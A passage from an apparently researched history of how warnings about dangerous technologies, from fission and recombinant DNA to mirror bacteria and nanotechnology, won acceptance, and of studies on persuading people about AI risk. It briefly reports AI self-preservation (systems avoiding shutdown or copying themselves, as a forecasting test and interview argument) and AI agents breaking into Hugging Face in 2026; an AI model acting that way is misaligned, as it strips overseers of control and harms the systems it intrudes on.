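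In March 1939, experiments at Columbia University by Leo Szilárd, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues suggested that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look just possible. German troops entered what was left of Czechoslovakia the same week. Szilárd and his friends asked physicists outside the dictatorships to keep submitting papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but to delay publication. British physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion. Fermi went along because he had been outvoted.

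Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to withhold its results. They needed results to raise money for nuclear power, and they wrongly believed that an American laboratory had already published the main finding. As far as they knew, the plan also came from two Central European refugees on the margins of Columbia's physics department. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. They published in April, and their paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Szilárd was right about the danger this time, but he still lacked the standing to get others to act on it.

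Szilard then relied on Albert Einstein's standing. In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs, and in October the government set up a committee on uranium. Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, gives the familiar account that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

Wellerstein doubts that the atomic bomb would have come any later if Szilárd and Einstein had never written to Roosevelt. Ord describes the committee set up in response to their letter as badly run and short of money. The United States spent only $15 million on the work before September 1942, against about $1.8 billion in the three years after. The turning point was a British report in 1941, which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The committee's chairman filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark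 Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and he and others won over Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research and had the power to start a full programme.

Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, studied Szilárd in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the renamed Singularity Institute. People had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk, and she wanted to know whether that was true. According to MIRI's summary, *New report*, she concluded that several of his predictions were good, but that the patent achieved nothing and the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

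Szilárd's second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940, after more pressure from him, Fermi's department head asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured carbon that year, gave up on it, and depended on heavy water, which they never had enough of. By that summer, a committee of American physicists was screening all papers on fission. Grace concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilárd's most important contribution.

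Governments acted on scientists' warning that an atomic bomb was possible, but gave them little say over what to do with it. In 1945 Szilárd organised a petition by 70 scientists against dropping the bomb on Japan. It probably never reached President Truman, according to *Linkpost* (Langosco, 2022), a summary of a longer report on the scientists' influence. Bohr had met Roosevelt the year before to urge cooperation with the Soviet Union, and came away encouraged. But a month later Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to keep the programme secret and put Bohr under surveillance.

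### Recombinant DNA

The leaders of molecular biology raised the alarm about recombinant DNA themselves, so nobody had to persuade them that it might be dangerous. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan and telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria got out. Berg consulted colleagues, found that none of them could rule out a disaster, and postponed the experiment.

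Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a fairly easy way to cut DNA from one organism and make it multiply inside another. When Boyer described the method at a conference in June 1973, the audience voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the chairs published their letter in *Science* that September. The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and ten others, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the group, such as those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied.

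The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up an advisory committee in October 1974. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and worked out how to resume the experiments. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and for riskier work they proposed using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The NIH issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976.

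No accident had happened, and the evidence consisted mostly of risks that nobody could rule out. But the people asking for a pause understood the work better than anyone and would lose time by stopping, so it was hard to accuse them of ignorance or envy. They also asked for a short delay, not an end to the research. It probably helped that they feared Congress would write the rules if they didn't.

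Insiders could also choose which dangers the warning covered. The organisers at Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people largely off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out much of what worried the public. The feared accidents never happened, the NIH started to relax its guidelines within a few years, and Watson said publicly that he regretted signing the 1974 letter.

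### Asteroid impacts

In 1949 the astronomer Ralph Baldwin argued that impacts, not volcanoes, had made most of the Moon's craters. He added that an explosion like the one that made the crater Tycho would be horrifying anywhere on Earth. Few people took notice. Most geologists distrusted explanations that relied on sudden catastrophes, and argued for decades about whether even Meteor Crater in Arizona was volcanic. In 1960 Eugene Shoemaker and two colleagues reported a kind of silica there that forms only under enormous pressure, which established that an impact had made the crater. Astronomers who tried to interest officials in the danger were still laughed at so much that they named the reaction "the giggle factor".

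Better evidence came by accident. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay, laid down when the dinosaurs died out, had taken to form. His father, the Nobel laureate Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is scarce in the Earth's crust but falls steadily from space in fine dust. More iridium would mean that the clay had taken longer to form. The clay in Italy had about 30 times the normal amount, and clay of the same age in Denmark about 160 times, far more than the dust could explain. In 1980 father and son, with the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, proposed that an asteroid had hit the Earth. Assuming that the layer covered the whole planet, they calculated from its iridium that the asteroid was roughly 10 kilometres across.

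Many palaeontologists resented a physicist explaining their subject to them, and Luis Alvarez made this worse by telling the *New York Times* that they were "more like stamp collectors" than scientists. But anyone with the right equipment could test the clay, and other laboratories found the same result at many sites. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater in Mexico of about the right size and age.

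Showing that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs did not persuade anyone to pay for a search for others that might hit the Earth. NASA held a workshop on the danger in 1981, chaired by Shoemaker, but never published its report. In 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed within 700,000 kilometres of the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress asked NASA for a study the next year. This led to a proposal for a network of telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but it went unfunded.

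In July 1994 more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter while much of the world watched on television. Some left dark scars about as wide as the Earth. The same week, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to make NASA plan a search. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years, and it met that goal slightly late. In 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

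The asteroid search had a great advantage over most responses to a warning because it also tested the warning. Each large asteroid that astronomers found and tracked was one less to worry about, so those who had been frightened had good reason to become much less so. There is no comparable way to test the warning about superintelligence.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. On its own it would work like an ordinary bacterium, but immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they could have trouble recognising this one.

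In 1992 scientists first warned against making mirror organisms, according to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), but others still hoped to build them. In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting, risky projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a leading candidate (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). That year the foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in all, for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

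Somebody at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had already taken up AI risk, suggested checking whether mirror life was dangerous. In 2019 the foundation began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study this and other threats, as Ornes also reports. The group that eventually formed included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and several of the people who had been trying to make mirror cells. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate, was one of its chairs, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025).

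In December 2024 the 38 members published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first. They had expected to find something that would stop a mirror bacterium, and examined the possibilities.

- Immune cells cut foreign proteins into pieces in order to recognise them, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies.
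- The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror one.
- Mirror bacteria could not digest many natural foods, but *E. coli* grows well on nutrients that have no handedness, and so would its mirror image.
- Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on a chemical not found in nature, but others could easily remove that safeguard once the organism existed.

They concluded that they could not rule out mirror organisms causing lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They wrote that nobody should make such organisms, or fund attempts to make them, unless strong evidence to the contrary emerged. They opposed new limits on the mirror-image molecules that chemists were developing as drugs.

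The authors were very hard to dismiss. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, they included 16 members of national academies, two Nobel laureates, and recipients of the 2019 grant money. Two of them, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had hoped to help create mirror life.

Their standing did not persuade everyone. In *Scientific American*'s "Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn", the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington said that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and probably not survive. He also questioned raising an alarm so long before the technology existed. His first objection is a scientific disagreement, and the obvious way to settle it is to build the organism, which the scientists who issued the warning want to prevent.

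Adamala said, in a news report summarised by Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, that by September 2025 virtually everyone in the small community that had wanted to build mirror cells had agreed not to. She co-wrote the warning, but in a field that small she would probably know. The proceedings of a National Academies workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), list Ellington among the participants. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing. In July 2026 Ireland knew of no group still working on it.

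Formal rules came more slowly. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) was still introducing the subject to officials who might never have heard of it, and estimated that the first mirror organism was 10 to 30 years away. But the geneticist George Church, one of the 38, is quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* as saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work.

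### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, imagined machines a few millionths of a millimetre in size that would put atoms exactly where their designers wanted them. These "assemblers" could build almost anything cheaply, including more assemblers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he mostly described the benefits, but he also warned that self-copying machines might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust, an outcome people called "grey goo".

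The book sold more than 100,000 copies, according to Reason's *Premature Prophets*, a review of a history by W. Patrick McCray. Drexler and his then wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute that same year to promote the subject. He had published a journal article on it in 1981, but his detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, did not appear until 1992.

Chemists thought Drexler had ignored how atoms behave. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. He said the fingers would not fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials.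 In their last exchange, in December 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children".

By then Smalley and many others had a large programme to protect. President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and President George W. Bush signed a law in December 2003 that gave it a permanent legal basis. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) incorrectly says that Bush created it in 2003. The earlier date matters because Bill Joy's article on self-copying machines came out three months after Clinton's announcement. Officials had just asked Congress for hundreds of millions of dollars when Joy, a famous computer scientist, proposed giving up part of the subject.

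The programme mostly funded chemistry and materials science, which produced things like better sunscreen. It largely excluded Drexler. By 2006 one physicist described him as "the name that can't be spoken in polite society", though McCray traces much of the enthusiasm that got the programme funded back to him. Yet the same 2003 law ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines, so Congress had put the danger Drexler warned about on the official agenda without the support of the relevant scientists.

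Muehlhauser, who studied the growth of young fields for Open Philanthropy, suspects three causes of Drexler's failure. Advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work, and chemists resented seeing an unproven idea get more attention than their own results. Advocates were also dismissive of chemistry, the field they most needed recruits from. Chemists responded with boundary work, treating the advocates as outsiders to science.

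Muehlhauser found the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and some 250 people had been frozen by about 2015. Its natural allies were cryobiologists, who study living tissue at low temperatures. According to a history by a cryonics advocate, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonics practitioners frauds until they were threatened with a lawsuit. They also changed the rules of their professional society to keep new practitioners out, and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser warns that the advocate may be biased.

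He doubts his own explanation too. Both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful, in which case better manners would have made no difference. Other cases support his doubt. Luis Alvarez insulted palaeontologists in a national newspaper and still won the argument. Early writers on AI risk addressed the public first, were often rude about mainstream researchers, and had no place on the AAAI panel of 2009, yet their concern later gained credibility. Alvarez had iridium as evidence and AI researchers eventually had systems that could talk, but Drexler never had an assembler to show.

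Outsiders may also miss detailed criticism by not having to face reviewers. McCray notes in *California Dreamin’* that people like Drexler worked largely outside the usual system of grants and peer review, sometimes by choice. This gave them freedom, but it also meant that few chemists had to examine Drexler's idea closely enough to say exactly what was wrong with it.

### How long each warning took

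The table uses the three milestones set out at the start of this history. The acceptance lag is the time from the public statement to the endorsement.

| Warning | Public statement | Endorsement | First official action | Acceptance lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1939 (secret patent in 1934) | 1939 | 1939: US uranium committee | Under 1 year (5 from the patent) |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974 | 1974: NIH committee, with guidelines in 1976 | 1 year |
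| Climate change | 1956 | 1965 | 1965: message from President Johnson to Congress | 9 years |
| Asteroid impacts | 1949 | 1981 | 1990: Congress asks NASA for a study | 32 years |
| Mirror bacteria | 1992 | 2024 | 2026: advice from the UN's scientific board | 32 years |
| Loss of control of AI | 1951 | 2023 | 2023: Bletchley declaration | 72 years |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 1986 | None | 2003: US law orders a study | No endorsement after 40 years |

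Several of these dates are debatable. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal would warm the planet, but he expected people to enjoy the warming. The climate row therefore starts with the physicist Gilbert Plass, who in 1956 called it an increasingly serious problem. It ends in 1965, when a panel of leading scientists told President Johnson that the changes could be harmful to people. Starting with Arrhenius and ending with the National Academy of Sciences' report of 1979 would give a lag of 83 years instead of 9.

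### What went with speed

In most of these cases, endorsement came soon after an event made the danger concrete. Einstein signed his letter within eight months of the news of fission. Berg's group published its appeal 13 months after Boyer described the new method, and NASA held its workshop a year after the iridium results. Johnson's advisers reported five years after Charles Keeling published measurements showing that carbon dioxide in the air was rising. The AI extinction statement came six months after ChatGPT's release.

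This pattern looks neater than it was because we choose the decisive event in hindsight. The major advance in image recognition in 2012 could have been the decisive event for AI, but it alarmed almost no one. Still, Szilárd got nowhere for five years and then found allies for the same basic idea within weeks of the news from Berlin, though his skill at persuasion had changed far less than the evidence had.

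In most of these cases, the new evidence showed that something was possible, not that it had hurt anyone. Experts who doubt that a machine or weapon can exist will not spend time on what it might do. Mirror bacteria are the exception, because 38 scientists agreed on the danger before anybody could build them. The scientists could infer the danger from known biology, since chemists had already tested mirror proteins and immunologists understood how immune recognition works. Nobody in 1970 could have done the same for AI, because there was no agreed theory of how a thinking machine would behave.

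Having insiders raise the warning seems to have helped, but it was not enough. Berg's colleagues listened to him within months, and Joliot-Curie doubted Szilárd partly because of who he was. But Turing, Wiener and Good were as senior as Berg, and their profession largely ignored them. Berg was warning about his own next experiment, and his readers had the same experiments planned, so they had to decide right away whether to go ahead. Computer scientists who agreed with Wiener in 1960 were not doing any work that his warning gave them reason to stop.

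Warnings also led to faster action when the remedy demanded little, though the link with faster belief is less clear. Mirror biologists had to give up one distant goal and could keep the profitable molecules. Molecular biologists lost a year or two. The asteroid search cost NASA a few million dollars a year, and even that took until 1998. Climate change called for a more expensive remedy. Leading scientists and a president acknowledged the problem in 1965, but governments did not agree on a treaty until 1992, and that treaty set no binding limits on emissions. Similarly, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement, which required nothing of them, but not the 2025 call for a ban.

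People may also find it easier to believe in a danger when the remedy is cheap, but these cases can't separate that effect from the other explanations. Recombinant DNA had respected insiders, a working experiment and a cheap remedy all at once, so it is impossible to tell which of them made the difference. The table's seven cases are also too few to cover all eight combinations of having or lacking these three features.

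The cases in the table are not a fair sample either. Most are famous because the warning proved important or at least won acceptance in the end, and nanotechnology is the only clear failure. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled the state of AI risk research in 2016 and partly because good histories of them existed, which forgotten warnings lack. Some of those forgotten warnings may have come from eminent insiders with good evidence and a cheap remedy. A fairer test would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew their outcomes.

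## Can money, institutions or argument speed acceptance?

People who want a warning taken seriously sooner can pay researchers to study the danger, give them somewhere to work, and argue with doubters, though they can't schedule a discovery like fission. Evidence about money and institutions comes from histories of research fields, which cover decades but have no control groups. Evidence about argument comes from experiments and surveys, which are easier to interpret but followed people for about six months at most.

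### Ten technology fields

Field-building is deliberate spending on workshops, jobs, fellowships, centres and journals to create a research field. It succeeds once the field is self-sustaining, meaning it can attract money and people without depending on one small group of backers. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who worked with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, studied how long it took ten fields, each aiming to develop a technology, to become self-sustaining. The fields were AI (up to 1974), fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, genetic circuits, DNA nanotechnology, lab-grown meat, Drexler's molecular manufacturing, and a programme to undo the damage of ageing.

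For each field and each year, mostly from 1920 to 2020, they answered 29 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an early prototype existed, whether at least five researchers were in regular contact, and whether the field had more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accepted a real chance of failure. They also chose the year in which each field became self-sustaining. They judged that quantum computing could still have faded away in 1993, when a few theorists relied on funding for basic science. In 1994, Shor's algorithm showed that a quantum computer could break widely used codes. By 1996 the US government was asking for research proposals, and they judged the field self-sustaining.

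Eight of the ten fields reached that point, a median of 18 years after the first deliberate work. Genetic circuits took 5 years, lab-grown meat took 63, and the other six took 16, 16, 17, 19, 26 and 26. Molecular manufacturing and the ageing programme had not reached it after 31 and 40 years respectively. Research on losing control of AI still depended on a few rich donors in 2016, 16 years after the Singularity Institute was founded, but that isn't unusually slow compared with these fields.

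In the 20 years before they became self-sustaining, most of the eight fields gained concrete things such as money, prototypes, a network of researchers and an important paper. Most became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate, public awareness of the technology or a government that considered it important. In quantum computing, the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk in the 1980s that attracted some interest, but the field stayed small until Shor's result.

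Famous supporters may still be useful to people with a warning. A working prototype can serve much of the same purpose as a famous supporter, but someone who warns about a machine that doesn't exist has no prototype to show.

Money was not enough. All eight successful fields had funders who tolerated failure, but some had them for more than ten years before becoming self-sustaining. The two unsuccessful fields also had such funding for a decade or more. Unlike the eight successes, they lacked an early prototype and faced pushback from mainstream scientists. These may not be separate causes, since chemists attacked Drexler's assemblers partly because nobody had built one. Snodin also warns that he and Kinniment probably knew of the two unsuccessful fields through effective altruist and futurist circles, where ambitious and disputed ideas are common. Quieter failures would have been harder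 to find.

The way they collected the data weakens the results further. For each field, the same person answered the 29 questions and chose the year of success, and often several years were plausible. Suppose a field could have become self-sustaining at any time between 1990 and 2000, and the coder has just noted that four factors appeared in 1994. Then 1994 will look like the natural choice, and the factors will seem to predict a date that was chosen partly because of them. *Overview*, a document on how the pair gathered their data, confirms that the answers about factors often influenced the choice of year.

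Snodin looked for signs of this bias and found one. The number of factors present was much more closely related to success in the same year than in the years just before or after. Part of this pattern could be real, because a single event can transform a field, as when a scientist served a lab-grown burger on television in 2013. Snodin also moved the dates at random by a few years and dropped three fields at a time, and the overall relationship held. So the result does not depend on exact dates, but these checks can't detect a more general bias, in which a coder who thinks a field is thriving may answer "yes" more readily to every question about it.

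### Bioethics

American bioethics is the best example of a small amount of money having a large effect. From the 1960s onwards, new procedures such as heart transplants raised ethical questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated, later raised more. The American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's judgement since 1903. Philosophers and theologians began to work on these questions full-time, and foundations paid many of them.

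The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops and published what became the leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser puts the total at $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

A 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools received 94 replies, and none of those schools required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Teachers of the new courses needed a textbook, and the one available was by bioethicists, because the medical profession had not written its own. Courts and government commissions also turned to bioethicists when ruling on subjects such as the withdrawal of life support.

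The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, thinks the profession's silence explains why this happened in America. European doctors had the same new machines and dilemmas, but their medical societies had never given up authority over ethics. The Dutch medical association negotiated the rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had little say. On this account, American foundations were paying people to do a job that nobody was doing, so they had no established experts to defeat. Karnofsky found a similar gap in AI when he concluded that no existing field was responsible for assessing the danger.

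Official action could be much faster than teaching. In 1983 only about 4 percent of larger American hospitals had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then recommended them and published a model law, and by 1985 the share had reached 60 percent. But the commission was recommending an idea that other people had already spent years working on.

### Law and economics

Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Henry Manne, its most effective promoter, raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and later to judges. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. Manne also ran a fellowship programme for economists who wanted law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic posts.

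In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began funding programmes at the most prestigious law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989.

The 40 percent figure shows that Manne got a hearing from a large share of a powerful profession, but not whether the judges agreed with what they heard or how they ruled afterwards. According to the political scientist Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser relies on, judges came because the seminars were intellectually stimulating.

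The ideas were also unusually easy to use. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that "a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow". He also remembered articles going from idea to acceptance by a major journal in four days. Young scholars who took up the subject could expect to publish quickly, but a paper on controlling superintelligence would probably have puzzled computer science reviewers in 2005.

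Conservative donors at first had less success with public-interest law firms, on which they spent millions of dollars. They organised the firms by region and tied them closely to local businesses, which tended to drop their free-market principles whenever government help was profitable. In 1980 a report by Michael Horowitz for one of the foundations criticised nearly the whole effort. The donors changed course, and firms founded around 1990 with a different approach won important cases at the Supreme Court. Since the donors and their broad aims stayed much the same, the change in what they funded probably explains the better results, though the courts had also become more conservative by then.

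### What would have happened without the money?

The figures for bioethics and law and economics show what happened after people spent money, but it is much harder to tell how much would have happened without the money. Transplants and research scandals would have forced someone to think about medical ethics in any case. Muehlhauser's impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, but he says it is hard to know for sure.

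Environmentalism shows that public concern can rise sharply without a central plan. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named air and water pollution among the problems most in need of government attention rose from 17 to 53 percent. Foundations gave many new environmental groups their first money, but Muehlhauser thinks the movement's growth was mostly organic and partly accidental. If a foundation had launched a large pollution programme in 1965, it might well have taken credit for a rise that would have happened anyway.

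Spending more does not guarantee a bigger change either. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on geriatrics, the medical care of old people. Muehlhauser has little doubt that this sped up the field, but geriatrics did not transform its subject as bioethics had with a small fraction of the money.

His cases are also a biased sample, because he looked for them partly in collections of philanthropic success stories. He found that the obvious methods "often work", but we can't tell from his sample how often they fail. A better test would compare fields that narrowly won a grant with similar fields that narrowly missed one.

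The same problem affects the grants that followed the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting, because machines were improving rapidly at the time. Field-building may still help, though money probably did more to prepare for the moments when people started to listen than to bring them about. American bioethicists had spent years on their subject when the courts needed answers, and donors had already paid for some of the AI safety work that Bengio turned to after ChatGPT.

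### Essays, talks and the public

A written argument costs almost nothing by comparison. Scott Alexander tested whether essays about AI risk change minds and reported the results on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). More than 3,000 of the blog's readers took part, and the last digit of each person's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10 percent of readers were fairly sure who had written theirs.

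He asked readers how concerned they were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Concern rose by about half a point on average. The four essays about AI did significantly better than the placebo, but none was clearly better than the others. All five groups ended with averages between 5 and 6, so the essays' advantage over the placebo was less than one point. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

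Birth dates have nothing to do with opinions about AI, so this design is stronger than any of the others here. However, one reader objected that people might report more concern out of politeness towards a writer they liked, and wondered whether a less popular blogger would get the same result. Another pointed out that 3,627 people answered the first survey and only 2,347 the second. If those who disliked the subject were more likely to drop out, the effect after a month would look more durable than it was, although this can't explain the rise on the first day. The readers were also unusual in that only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate.

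A newer study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average probability given to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

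The reported median rose much more, from 50 to 70 percent, but mostly because people chose between wide ranges instead of giving exact numbers. A few people moving up one range was enough to shift the median from "40–60%" to "60–80%".

Newcomers changed their minds most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. They also became more confident in their answers, which is somewhat worrying after one hour with an advocate. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, nobody raised their estimate and 2 lowered it.

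The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of the two people running the survey. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and 93 percent already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Nobody checked later whether the change lasted. The talk may well have changed people's views, but the study can't show how much it would change those of an ordinary audience.

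Conversation may be more powerful than money or institutions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes an experiment in which people talked with either an AI system or a professional fundraiser, and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, but the AI raised about 11 pence more per person than they did. The experiment was not about AI risk, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than changing a view of the future. It does suggest that persuading the public at scale is becoming cheap for every side of an argument, including companies that want people to stop worrying.

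### Conversations with AI researchers

AI researchers are harder to reach, but they matter more because the public and politicians rely on them to judge whether the danger is real. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) attributes their doubts to several causes, including a conflict of interest and ignorance of the literature. If ignorance is the main cause, explaining the argument should help.

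In February and March 2022, Vael Gates put two arguments for concern about advanced AI to 97 people. The first was that a very intelligent system would fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and the second was that it would have a reason to avoid being switched off. According to *Interviews*, Gates's page on the project, 92 of the 97 were randomly selected from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading AI conferences, and the other five were recommended. About three-quarters of those interviewed had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, the work of making systems pursue the goals people intend. They were split on whether the two arguments were valid.

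Five to six months after being interviewed, 51 percent of the AI researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so it can't explain these answers. This is the best result for argument among working AI researchers, but it relies on self-reports, and there was no comparison group of similar researchers who weren't interviewed. A lasting effect on beliefs also need not mean more concern, since someone could come away with a clearer idea of why they disagreed.

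Few of the researchers were ready to change careers. Gates asked 55 of them whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who said no wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems first.

Yampolskiy may be right that many researchers do not know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found in 2025 that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. But Yampolskiy also compares some sceptics to climate change deniers and treats their doubts mainly as something to cure. That is a poor way to win over experts, as Drexler's followers discovered with chemists. It also assumes that people who understand the argument will accept it.

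### When both sides know the arguments

The Forecasting Research Institute tested that assumption twice. The first test was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 forecasters took part. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear war, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so they had reason to argue well and to listen.

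The specialists started out more pessimistic than the other group, especially about AI, and remained so. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months.

The second test was smaller and more intensive. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The participants read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

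In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic started the debate giving a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. Each had moved by about a fifth of its starting value, but the worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the debate.

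Ignorance does not explain this, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor does a conflict of interest, since most superforecasters do not earn their living from AI. The two sides also largely agreed about the technology. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried side started from what had happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

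The institute also asked participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides. A small effect is understandable, because if both sides had agreed that one upcoming test would settle the matter, and had agreed on its likely result, they would not have disagreed so much already.

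The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. It would be interesting to know what they thought of the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

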